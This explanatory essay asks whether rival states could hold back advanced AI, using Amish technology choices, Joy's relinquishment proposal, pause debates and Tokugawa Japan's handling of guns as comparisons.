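# Can societies hold back a technology while states compete? The Amish example and advanced AI

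## What technological restraint means and who is competing over AI

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology, or to delay it, even though it is within reach and offers some advantage. The usual example is the Amish, Christian communities in North America whose members travel by horse and buggy and decide together which new devices to admit. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), writers cite them as proof that people can refuse a technology. Brian Boyd did so in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024. "Amistics" is a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. Boyd wants families, churches and school boards to make these choices about AI deliberately, before using it becomes a habit. A Prospect columnist also looked to the Amish when considering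 what to do about language models.

The common reply is that states, unlike the Amish, have rivals to fear. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes the success of Amish rules to separation from outside competition. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays, for example, loses no trade to his neighbours because they close too. In *Why Technology Can’t Fulfill*, a 2009 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who has often visited Amish communities, pointed out that they buy their metal, kerosene and solar panels from the society around them and join no armed forces, which leaves their defence to other people. Robert Bellafiore makes the same point with an example from fiction in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins*, published in The New Atlantis. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler imagined a country, Erewhon, whose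 people had got rid of their machines, and he had to put it in a remote valley because a less cautious enemy would have conquered it anywhere else.

Both sides of this exchange can be right. An Amish district can do without cars even if its neighbours drive, but a country that does without advanced AI still has to live with how its rivals use it. The dispute is over how bad that would be and whether the rivals could be brought to hold back too.

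### Declining, delaying, limiting and undoing

The word "restraint" covers several acts, some much harder than others. Declining a technology means never adopting it, as the stricter Amish declined the car when cars were new. A government can decline early, by not building the technology, or late, by building it but not using it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, reserves "restraint" for withholding a technology indefinitely and treats delay as a separate, milder strategy.

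Most proposals to pause AI are proposals for delay. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, supports delay because safety research takes time. He particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how a delay might end. The United States and China would agree in advance on a red line that triggers the pause and on the methods of control they would need to see before development resumed. Without a test like this for ending it, a delay can become a permanent refusal without anyone having decided on one.

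A community or a state can also keep a technology but rule out some of its uses. Boyd would like a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. As a more achievable step, he suggests a rule that lets AI target tanks and planes but not people. He looks to legislators and international law here because local communities, on which he relies for nearly everything else, cannot make such a rule.

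Undoing means withdrawing a technology that is already in use. The Amish sometimes do this. In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, Kelly reports that elders ruled against credit cards after a trial period in which farmers ran into debt. The rest of us, he writes, are "good at trying first; not good at relinquishing", except as individuals. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the 80,000 Hours podcast one reason in 2025 why relinquishing is hard. Once people have invested money and expertise in a system, it acquires what historians call technological momentum. Americans spread their cities out to suit the car, and now find it hard to get dense, walkable centres back. The pause that Alexander describes would avoid this difficulty, at least at first, because both countries would slow the training of new systems while people kept using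 the ones they have.

By definition, restraint means holding back a technology that is within reach and worth having. A state that abandons a weapon because the weapon does not work is not showing restraint.

### Holding back alone or together

Unilateral restraint means that one actor holds back whatever the others do. Coordinated restraint means that several actors hold back, each because the others do or because someone compels them all.

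Carlsmith describes two ways for an AI developer to hold back alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the spare months on safety work before its competitors catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. The main advantage of both options is that they don't need anyone else's consent. But the first gives a developer only as much time as its lead, and the second doesn't stop the remaining developers from creating the danger that made it drop out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that if one country adopts strict safety rules and others do not, development may move to wherever oversight is weakest.

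Coordination would stop these leaks, but someone has to organise it. Within a country, the government can do that with a law that binds every company at once, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about such laws. No such authority exists between countries. Maas sets out why sceptics expect neither unilateral nor coordinated restraint from the leading AI powers. They think the advantages of AI are too great for any state to forgo alone, and that a joint ban would be too hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce because the technology moves quickly and has both civilian and military uses.

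People arguing about restraint often have different kinds in mind, one side a mutual pause and the other a unilateral one. In Alexander's piece, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement with mutual inspections, and the opponent keeps replying that China would pull ahead if America stopped. The opponent is a caricature, but Alexander's complaint is fair, and he supports it with quotations from Pause AI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the field. The group asks for an international treaty and says that China must sign it. The supporter in the dialogue also concedes the serious objections, that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat.

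This confusion also affects the Amish example. The Amish gave up the car while everyone around them kept driving, so their restraint was unilateral. The objection that they have no rivals therefore applies to unilateral restraint, and is much weaker against an agreement under which rivals stop too.

### Joy's proposal of relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the question for AI early. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The only realistic course he could see was "relinquishment: to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", and he was prepared to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to achieve it. This goes well beyond the Amish practice of declining to use existing inventions,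 because Joy wanted to keep some technologies from being invented at all.

Joy cited a precedent from a state with rivals, the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons, according to a press report on the website of IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy. He said scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics so that compliance with the limits could be checked. This is the weaker part of the proposal, because a code binds only the scientists who accept it, and a government that wants the technology can look for those who do not.

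Kurzweil (2000) quickly replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He rejected relinquishing whole fields but accepted it in narrow cases. For example, he backed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should give up developing devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another early reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, dismissed global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic". More than twenty years later, Maas judged Joy's understanding of the particular risks to be partly out of date. He thought that whether people could give up a powerful technology if their survival required it was still an open question, and that too few people had studied it.

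### Compute, the frontier and superintelligence

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous calculation over a large body of data on specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model for users takes further calculation, called inference. "Compute" means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they do. It matters to the argument because it is physical. Carlsmith observes that research, training and inference at the leading edge all need large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, and that this gives anyone trying to restrain AI a good deal of leverage. Algorithmic progress reduces that leverage because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

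The "frontier" is the set of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Dafoe calls the word almost a term of art for large models such as Google's Gemini. Many people who want to regulate the frontier have used compute to define where it begins. In a 2023 debate that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the participants disagreed about nearly everything except the rough shape of a successful pause. Governments would ban models above some line, for example those trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4, and would leave smaller ones alone or send them through a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Such a line becomes outdated as the frontier moves past it and algorithmic progress lets models below the line do what once took a model above it.

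States are competing over advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier that can do most skilled intellectual work. Superintelligence would go further, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a general intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. The US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots.

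Some people want restraint because they fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which could lead to human extinction. Others worry about misuse, such as help in making biological weapons, or about the power that the strongest AI would give its owners. Carlsmith shares this last worry but notes that it also applies to enforcing restraint, since an international body strong enough to restrain every developer would itself hold a dangerous amount of power.

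### The competitors in late 2026

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models. These systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but Chinese models lead among those that anyone can download and run.

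A lead in AI can close within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra calculation before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the release of o1 helped competitors catch up quickly by showing them that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. They also point to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models at industrial scale.

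The American advantage looks larger in compute. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which paraphrases another essay by Alexander, puts it at about ten to one, though US policy on chip exports could move it to as much as thirty to one or as little as 1.7 to one. If the ten-to-one figure is roughly right, that advantage has produced a lead of only months. The same paraphrase describes Chinese developers as "fast followers" who concentrate on applications, so the two countries may not be competing for quite the same thing.

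American officials nevertheless talk of a race, in statements collected by Arbel and Tokson. The White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and set global dominance as the aim. Vice President Vance suggested that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who disagrees with the administration on most other issues, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. In Washington, this fear is used to argue against even modest domestic regulation, not just against a pause.

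### Three positions on restraint between rivals

On one view, competing states cannot hold back a technology. Dafoe responds to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." In his theory of history, any group can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it. The first group must then adopt the technology or lose its resources to the second.

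Arbel and Tokson dispute that the competition over AI is a race. They see a continuing competition with no finish line, in which leads are temporary because knowledge spreads. They conclude that a government gives up far less than officials suppose if it regulates AI as it regulates other industries.

Carlsmith and the campaigners for a treaty hold a third view, that the pressure to race is real but rivals may be able to restrain each other, provided each can see what the other is doing. Carlsmith calls complete success only "a live possibility".

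Much of the disagreement is about incentives, specifically whether a state does better by racing whatever its rival does or only if the rival races too. History also provides evidence, including weapons that states have given up or limited and civilian technologies that societies have held back or withdrawn. An agreement on AI would work only if the parties could detect a rival secretly training a forbidden system, and if their governments signed the agreement and stayed in it once it required sacrifices.

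## How the Amish choose technology and what protects their choice

Each Amish church district, a congregation that worships in its members' homes, decides for itself which technologies to allow, and no national body sets the rules. The *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, lists 3,285 districts in North America, generally of 20 to 40 households each. Districts pay attention to what nearby districts allow because they want to stay in fellowship with them, but their rules still differ widely. Some Amish people operate computerised saws, while others, in upstate New York, will not speak into a phone and ask neighbours to make their calls.

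### How a district decides

Each district has an Ordnung (German for "order"), the set of rules its members live by. The rules cover dress and leisure as well as machinery, and the Young Center's *Regulations* describes them as usually unwritten. Amish people promise to obey the Ordnung at baptism, usually between the ages of 17 and 21. Members who break the promise face church discipline and may eventually be excommunicated.

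Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) how the rules on technology change. Twice a year, before communion, the members of a district review and reaffirm the Ordnung. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he controls the agenda, so he can postpone a vote on something new or ignore an innovation that is already spreading. The legal scholar David Friedman thinks bishops have much more power. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* reports his view that most members do what the bishop wants, which makes the bishop something like a dictator whose subjects can move to another congregation.

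Most decisions are made between these meetings. A new device usually arrives because somebody starts using it. The formal review mainly confirms old customs, which leaves members free to try things that no custom covers. For example, a district may forbid telephones in the house without settling how far from the house a shared telephone must stand. Over months or years, other members see how the device affects its users and discuss it. The district may then accept the device, ask its users to give it up, or settle on a modified version, with the burden of proof always on those who want the change.

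The Amish judge a device mainly by its effect on the community. A minister told Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, that his church tries to find out how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". According to Peaceful Societies, an academic website that summarises Wetmore's 2007 article, the Amish also like technologies that keep them visibly different from their neighbours, and the buggy does this very well.

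According to Nolt, the Amish most fear a technology's power to make people independent of one another. This explains why they distinguish between using something and owning it, which outsiders often take for hypocrisy. Someone who hires a driver still depends on another person, unlike someone who owns a car. The Amish object to electricity from the public grid for a related reason. A house with a socket in every room is ready for any appliance, so the family has in effect accepted new devices before considering them. Batteries, propane and compressed air let a family power one thing at a time. Many Amish workshops run their tools on compressed air, and one minister told Wetmore that nobody had yet worked out how to run a television that way.

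The rules also depend on the place. They are strictest in schools, which have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. They are looser in homes, and looser still in barns and workshops. A builder working for outsiders on a distant site may use tools that his church would not let him keep at home.

### The telephone, the car and the tractor

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines caused a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones as a group. But families still needed to make some calls, so they put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. Nolt found Amish advertisements that list the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone.

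Mobile phones reopened the question in the early 1990s, when Amish builders began using them on sites that had no landlines yet. Nolt thinks most churches would gradually have accepted a phone that only made calls. Texting, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access changed the argument, because Amish churches had already ruled out the internet. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone warned young people in Lancaster about the danger. His main objection was that the phone made a person's choices private. He argued that people need their community's help to choose well, and that the community can't give it if it doesn't see their choices.

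Several districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania then settled on a substitute, and members replaced their mobile phones with a wireless box connected to an ordinary cordless handset. They could carry it to a building site, but it could not send texts and was too big to hide. Lindsay Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar "black-box phone" in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. Its makers deliberately made it bulky, and it plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The whole crew shares it and can hear every call.

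Old Order Amish, the largest traditional branch, may ride in cars but may not own them. An Amish saw operator quoted in Amish America's *NYT* said, "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together." The usual reason, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?*, is that a family with a car can spend long periods apart and travel easily to places the church considers worldly. Buggies all go at about the same speed and look much alike, so they also give people little chance to show off.

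Districts have very different rules on tractors. Some farmers keep a tractor at the barn, where its engine can drive other machinery, but do not take it into the field. The Young Center's *Technology* lists this among the distinctions that puzzle outsiders. A bishop whom Nolt interviewed explained the preference for horses by saying that a horse gets tired and the farmer then has to stop, whereas a tractor can go all day. Other communities allow tractors in the field if they have no rubber tyres. Without them, a tractor can still till the soil but is a poor substitute for a car.

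### Growth, rule-breaking and business

The Amish population has kept growing under these limits. The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. Their numbers double about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join the church as adults. Hardly any outsiders join. The count includes only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so it leaves out congregations that have adopted the car. It is still good evidence that communities can keep these rules and thrive.

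Members also break the rules. Ems, a media scholar at Butler University, spent three years studying Amish settlements and interviewed about 30 of their leading members. She repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules. One, a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account, told her that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems does not regard this as cheating, though an inspector checking an arms agreement would count the same phones as violations. She thinks members adapt the rules to their work through constant conversation with their families and churches. She may be right, but her reading rests partly on interviews with leaders, who have reason to describe their communities as orderly.

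Business puts more pressure on the rules than farming did. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them had become entrepreneurs. It interviewed a deli owner who kept his accounts with pencil and paper but would have loved to use accounting software. The sociologist Donald Kraybill told the station that the owner's church might hesitate because the Amish see life as a journey to heaven and fear becoming too embedded in the world. Nolt heard Amish business owners argue that phones had become essential, especially after the recession of 2009 increased competition for customers.

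Amish inventors and suppliers have found ways to reduce this pressure. A Mennonite built a "plain computer" in 2005 that handles documents and spreadsheets but has no internet connection, sound or games. Ems met a furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online. He now receives their emails by fax through a service popular with the Amish. This is slower than email but has kept him in business.

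These cases weaken the common claim that Amish restraint works because the Amish face no outside competition. Within the settlement, a shopkeeper may be safe from rivals, but a furniture maker who sells to the public has to compete with outsiders. When the Amish compete with outsiders, they have usually compromised, usually by allowing more technology.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

Generative AI has reached some of these businesses. Erik German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). Daniel Wengerd is a minister whose church has banned smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. He had used a chatbot to help write a Valentine to his wife, who noticed that it did not sound like him.

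Most uses are more ordinary, such as drafting emails and contracts. Ian Wengerd, Daniel's cousin, owns a metal-fabrication company that has about 30 staff and does some work for the state and federal governments. If he had only a fax machine and voicemail, he said, "I'd have to shut my doors." Maggie Harrison Dupré notes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that these men go online almost entirely at work. A 19-year-old cousin said this protects him, because he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

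Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 39,000. But the estimate could easily miss users like Lewis Wengerd, whom Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes. His church bans smartphones, so when he needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer nearby, he called ChatGPT's telephone number on his flip phone. Because a smartphone ban doesn't block a chatbot that answers ordinary calls, his church would have to decide about the chatbot itself. AI is still at the stage where some members are trying it and others are watching.

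### Protection in wartime

The Amish believe in nonresistance, which means they will not fight in wars, serve as police officers or sue in court. Amish America's *The Amish & Nonresistance* describes how Jacob Hochstetler, an Amish settler, kept to this belief during the French and Indian War of the 1750s. When Native Americans attacked his home, he forbade his sons to shoot back. The attackers killed his wife and two of his children and took him and two other sons captive. The Amish still honour his example, but American police and soldiers now protect them from such attacks.

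In wartime the country has expected something in return. According to Jim Cates in *The Amish and War (Part 2)*, prison was the main alternative to fighting during the First World War. Two young brothers from a related religious group, the Hutterites, died in a military prison. The Amish spoke German and would not fight Germany, so some neighbours thought them traitors, and vandals attacked their property. By the Second World War the government had set up civilian service for conscientious objectors. Most drafted Amish men accepted it, although some still chose prison. Amish children would not join their classmates in collecting milkweed, whose fibres went into flotation devices for the war effort.

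Civilian service often placed young Amish men in city hospitals, and some came back with wives of other faiths or did not join the church at all. By the Vietnam War, this worried Amish leaders enough that they formed a national Steering Committee in 1967. The committee persuaded the government to let the men work on farms among other Amish people instead.

Critics have long called the Amish free riders. According to Cates, Americans argued during the Second World War that if everyone believed what the Amish believed, Germany or Japan would rule the United States, so the Amish enjoyed a safety that other people died for. Part of the Amish reply is that God established worldly governments with their own rules, which Christians should respect but need not help enforce by violence. A more practical reply is that Amish men in civilian service did essential work that freed others to fight, and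 that the Amish pay income tax, part of which goes to the armed forces.

These replies may settle whether the Amish treat their neighbours fairly. But the Amish still depend on outsiders for protection, because people who shared their beliefs could not provide it. The argument about AI relies on this dependence, not on whether the Amish deserve protection.

The Amish were less secure in Europe. They began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s, and over the next two centuries many left for North America to find land and escape persecution and military service. Those who stayed gradually joined Mennonite churches. The last separate Amish congregation, at Ixheim in Germany, merged with its Mennonite neighbours in 1937. *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (Amish America, 2026) reports that horse-and-buggy Amish now live only in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Bolivia. Emigration and assimilation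 had shrunk the European churches well before cars were common, so their disappearance is little evidence of whether people can refuse machines, but it suggests that a small separate church needs a government that will leave it alone.

### Exemptions from the law

American law accommodates the Amish in several ways, and judges' reasons show how far this tolerance extends. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned three fathers who had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required attendance until 16 and fined each father $5. The Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It accepted that the attendance law could force the Amish either to assimilate or to move somewhere more tolerant. It also stressed that they supported themselves, refused welfare and lived in a way that "interferes with no rights or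 interests of others".

The protection covers only religious beliefs. If the Amish had rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Court would have ruled against them. A secular community that wanted to keep its children away from AI could not rely on this precedent.

Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982) set a limit. Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes, on condition that they gave up the benefits and that their community looked after its own dependants. Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, had not paid the taxes on the wages of his Amish employees. The government assessed him for more than $27,000, and the justices unanimously ruled against him. Chief Justice Burger wrote that people who choose to enter commerce cannot impose the limits of their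 faith on laws that bind everyone else doing business. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but noted that exempting such a small group would have cost very little. The majority worried about how many other groups might ask for the same exemption. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers and their Amish employees.

### The freedom to leave

Amish restraint also depends on letting people leave. Nobody is born a full member, and those who dislike their district's rules can look for another district. In 1912 a dispute over telephones divided the Amish settlement at Kalona, Iowa. Many members who wanted change left for a more liberal church, and two years later seven families who wanted stricter discipline moved to another county. Departures like these help the remaining members agree, because the people who disagree most have gone.

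Leaving can be very hard. Ems reports that excommunicated members can find the shunning devastating, and that Amish children receive relatively little formal education. Wisconsin had argued in *Yoder* that children who later left would be poorly prepared for life outside, but the Court called this speculative. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children's own wishes should count.

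An Amish farmer who leaves and buys a car does little harm to the people who stay, but a country with strict AI rules could be harmed if a company left and built the same system for a rival.

### Where the comparison with states fails

Most states have no protector like the one the Amish have, and a state that declines AI alone may have nobody to rely on if AI brings a decisive military advantage. A country whose ally has a strong army is a partial exception. It could decline some military uses of AI and rely on the ally to keep up with rivals, as the Amish rely on other Americans, but the ally itself could not decline those uses.

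The Amish also live beside a much stronger society that has chosen to tolerate them. When that tolerance has failed, they have been able to move. The Young Center lists a favourable government among their reasons for starting new settlements. A country cannot move away from its rivals, and no court can order those rivals to leave it alone. Tokugawa Japan, which restricted guns and foreign contact for more than two centuries, is a closer parallel because it was a country.

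Small size helps the Amish. They make up about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, so exempting them places little burden on everyone else, as Justice Stevens observed. Their districts are also small enough for members to notice what their neighbours own. The bulky telephones work because everyone can see and hear them. The businessman in Lancaster objected to smartphones because they escape that notice. A state trying to restrain AI would have to monitor strangers in companies and foreign governments who have good reasons to hide what they are doing. It would also have less room to learn from mistakes than the Amish, who have thousands of districts that can see the result of one district's bad rule and avoid it.

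The most important difference is the kind of harm. The Amish refuse cars mainly to keep their own families close, and other people's driving does little to undermine that. Some harms from AI are similar. A family worried that its children will lose the habit of thinking for themselves can keep chatbots out of the house. But refusing to build a dangerous AI system doesn't protect a community if someone else builds it and loses control of it or uses it to make a biological weapon. Holding back prevents these harms only if others hold back too. Outsiders' AI already affects the Amish in smaller ways. For example, someone has used it to create a fake Amish woman who gives health advice on Instagram and has more than 300,000 followers.

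### Copying the deliberation without the isolation

Several writers who recommend the Amish example want other people to copy how the Amish decide, not how they live. In *Learning from the Amish*, a chapter of political philosophy, Mathias Risse (2023) argues that technology should be about as central to mainstream politics as it is to Amish life. He reasons that technology is never neutral and shapes how people live together, so leaving it to develop by itself is already a political choice.

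In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), Ethan Zuckerman applies the idea to his own profession, scholarship. He tried Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, and judged that its summaries would earn a graduate student fairly high marks. He wanted scholars to ask what such a tool would do to them before relying on it, because students who never learn to read and synthesise for themselves may become worse scholars. The Berkman Klein Center's short notice of the essay, also titled *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), presents it as a call to reconsider the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines that threatened their trades. Zuckerman admits he does not know whether scholars can slow AI down.

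Boyd's word for this kind of choosing, "Amistics", was in use before the current wave of chatbots. Tom Chatfield wrote about it in New Philosopher's *The art of Amistics* in 2018. In Stephenson's novel, every culture makes such choices, often without noticing, but the Amish make them knowingly. Boyd adds in The New Atlantis that parents find it much easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends do not have one either. This kind of coordinated restraint works on a small scale without military force or geographic isolation.

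A school or a profession can deliberate about AI without giving up its country's defence, so the objection that the Amish depend on other people's protection does not apply to these proposals. A more serious difficulty is that Amish deliberation may not work without the rest of Amish life. Members of an Amish district share a faith, have promised to obey the district's rules and can lose their place in the community if they do not. Boyd recognises this difficulty and doubts that even a school district superintendent has a coherent enough idea of what education is for to decide how classrooms should use AI. He thinks many communities would have to rebuild themselves first. Ems also warns against adopting the Amish model in full.

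The Amish example refutes the claim that people must adopt whatever technology is available. The Amish have refused useful machines for more than a century, and in Lancaster they gave up telephones they already had. But the example does not support the claim that a state could safely decline advanced AI while its rivals continued, because the Amish have never had to defend themselves against the people whose machines they refuse. It also cannot show whether rivals could agree to stop together, since the Amish never asked their neighbours to give up the car.

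## The case that competing states cannot hold back

The Amish can refuse a technology because other people defend them. The argument that rival states cannot do the same starts from a state that has to defend itself. In its strongest form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some technologies give the states that adopt them a large military or economic advantage.
2. When several rivals could adopt such a technology, at least one of them eventually will.
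3. A state that falls far enough behind its rivals can no longer protect its own choices, including the choice to do without the technology.
4. So a state that holds back will either give up its restraint in order to keep up, or hold out until a stronger state puts an end to it.

In The New Atlantis, Robert Bellafiore argues that competing states have to develop a new technology whether or not it is good for anyone. He thinks it puts them in the "security dilemma" that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. A state that arms itself for safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all of them end up worse off. Bellafiore argues that even if AI caused mass unemployment and left people helpless without a chatbot, the United States would still have to develop it quickly to stay ahead of China.

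This reasoning works for harms that a state is willing to let its own people suffer, but it works less well for the danger that developers will lose control of their AI systems. A state gains no power from a system it cannot control, so it would not get the advantage that the argument assumes.

The claim that some technologies confer power is well supported. According to *Engines of Power*, a paper Dafoe co-wrote, the deepest military changes have arguably come more from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer than from narrow ones such as the aircraft carrier. If AI is like electricity, a state cannot protect itself just by matching its rivals' AI weapons, because AI would also improve their factories, laboratories and supply lines.

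Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that the basic method for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so if one group declines to make a discovery, another probably will. States don't need to make the discovery themselves, because they get most of their technology from abroad. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up this borrowing when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. If they are right, states have more room to hold back when competition is weaker.

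The argument depends mostly on the claim that a state that falls behind can no longer protect its choices. But states often lag in some technology and stay independent. Most have no aircraft carriers, for example. The argument works only if the advantage is large enough for a rival to dictate terms, the rival is willing to use it, and no ally can step in. Supporters believe advanced AI would give its owner an advantage that large, but competition alone does not guarantee this.

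### Competition as a form of selection

Dafoe's version of the argument is a theory of history that he calls military–economic adaptationism. He developed it as a doctoral student to explain a disagreement among scholars. Those who study particular inventions closely see people making choices and conclude that technology could have developed in many ways, while those who study centuries of history see long trends that nobody seems to have chosen. One of Dafoe's examples is farming, which spread across the world although it appears to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

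His explanation is that competition selects among societies. A small group can live as it likes for a while, but a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it has to compete economically with other ways of life. Eventually it also faces military competition, though perhaps only after decades or centuries of peace. After enough contests, most surviving societies use the stronger technology, even if none of them wanted a world in which everyone had to.

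One objection is that wars are rare and most decisions about technology have nothing to do with them. Dafoe replies that people anticipate defeat. Just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes that crash, governments imagine losing a war and change course before it happens. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If both defeat and the fear of defeat count as selection, almost any decision to adopt a technology can be made to fit. Dafoe partly concedes this, acknowledging that an outsider could equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of military greatness.

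The theory is also vague about timing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion does not shape its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that this could weaken the selection. He maintained that it still operates, partly because politicians who warn of losing ground to an adversary can still win reforms at home. How much time there would be for a pause in AI development depends on whether the selection acts within months or over two centuries.

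### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

To test the theory, Dafoe looked for a society that had rejected a technology it seemed to need, given its military position. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. Japan is also the favourite example of people who believe a country can give up a weapon.

Japanese lords fought one another for much of the sixteenth century. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. They soon added a waterproof cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. When Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, units with firearms made up about 30 percent of its army. By then Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified the country, and the Tokugawa family took power after his death.

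Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the best-known version of what happened next in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. He argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. According to Kirkus Reviews, Perrin credits them with seeing that better weapons killed faster and diminished people. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, thought Perrin told the story well but could not see how it proved one of the large lessons he drew from it, that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life.

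Japanese historians reject the story itself. The article *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out what they have found in the archives since the 1980s. Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender all their weapons in 1588, but in practice the order mainly restricted who could carry swords, a mark of the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. A lord who surveyed the main parts of his domain in 1641 counted 2,173 guns in villagers' hands. In another domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while warriors had 200.

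The Japanese did largely stop shooting at one another. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on each other. Villagers who took guns to a protest used them to signal. Villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village took a man's gun away because his neighbours thought he was selfish. The main exception was an uprising in 1637 and 1638, in which both sides shot to kill. Afterwards one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

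Perrin was right that gun-making declined. From 1607 the shoguns restricted who could make guns, and they paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any. In Sakai, a major centre of the trade, output fell from about 2,500 guns a year in the 1660s to 500 or fewer around 1700. Japan also stopped improving its guns. The Japanese knew about the newer flintlock from 1643 but treated it as a curiosity. Historians estimate that the country still had 150,000 to 200,000 guns, so Dafoe went too far when he told 80,000 Hours that Japan paid its gunsmiths to stop until "the technology was forgotten".

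The shoguns' main motive was to stay in power. The lords under them had private armies, and some had fought against the Tokugawa family. The shoguns required the lords to spend long periods in the capital and kept their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched travellers heading to the capital for guns and those leaving it for escaping hostages. Tokugawa Japan is therefore also an example of armed rivals holding back together for more than two centuries. They held back because a government above them could watch and punish them.

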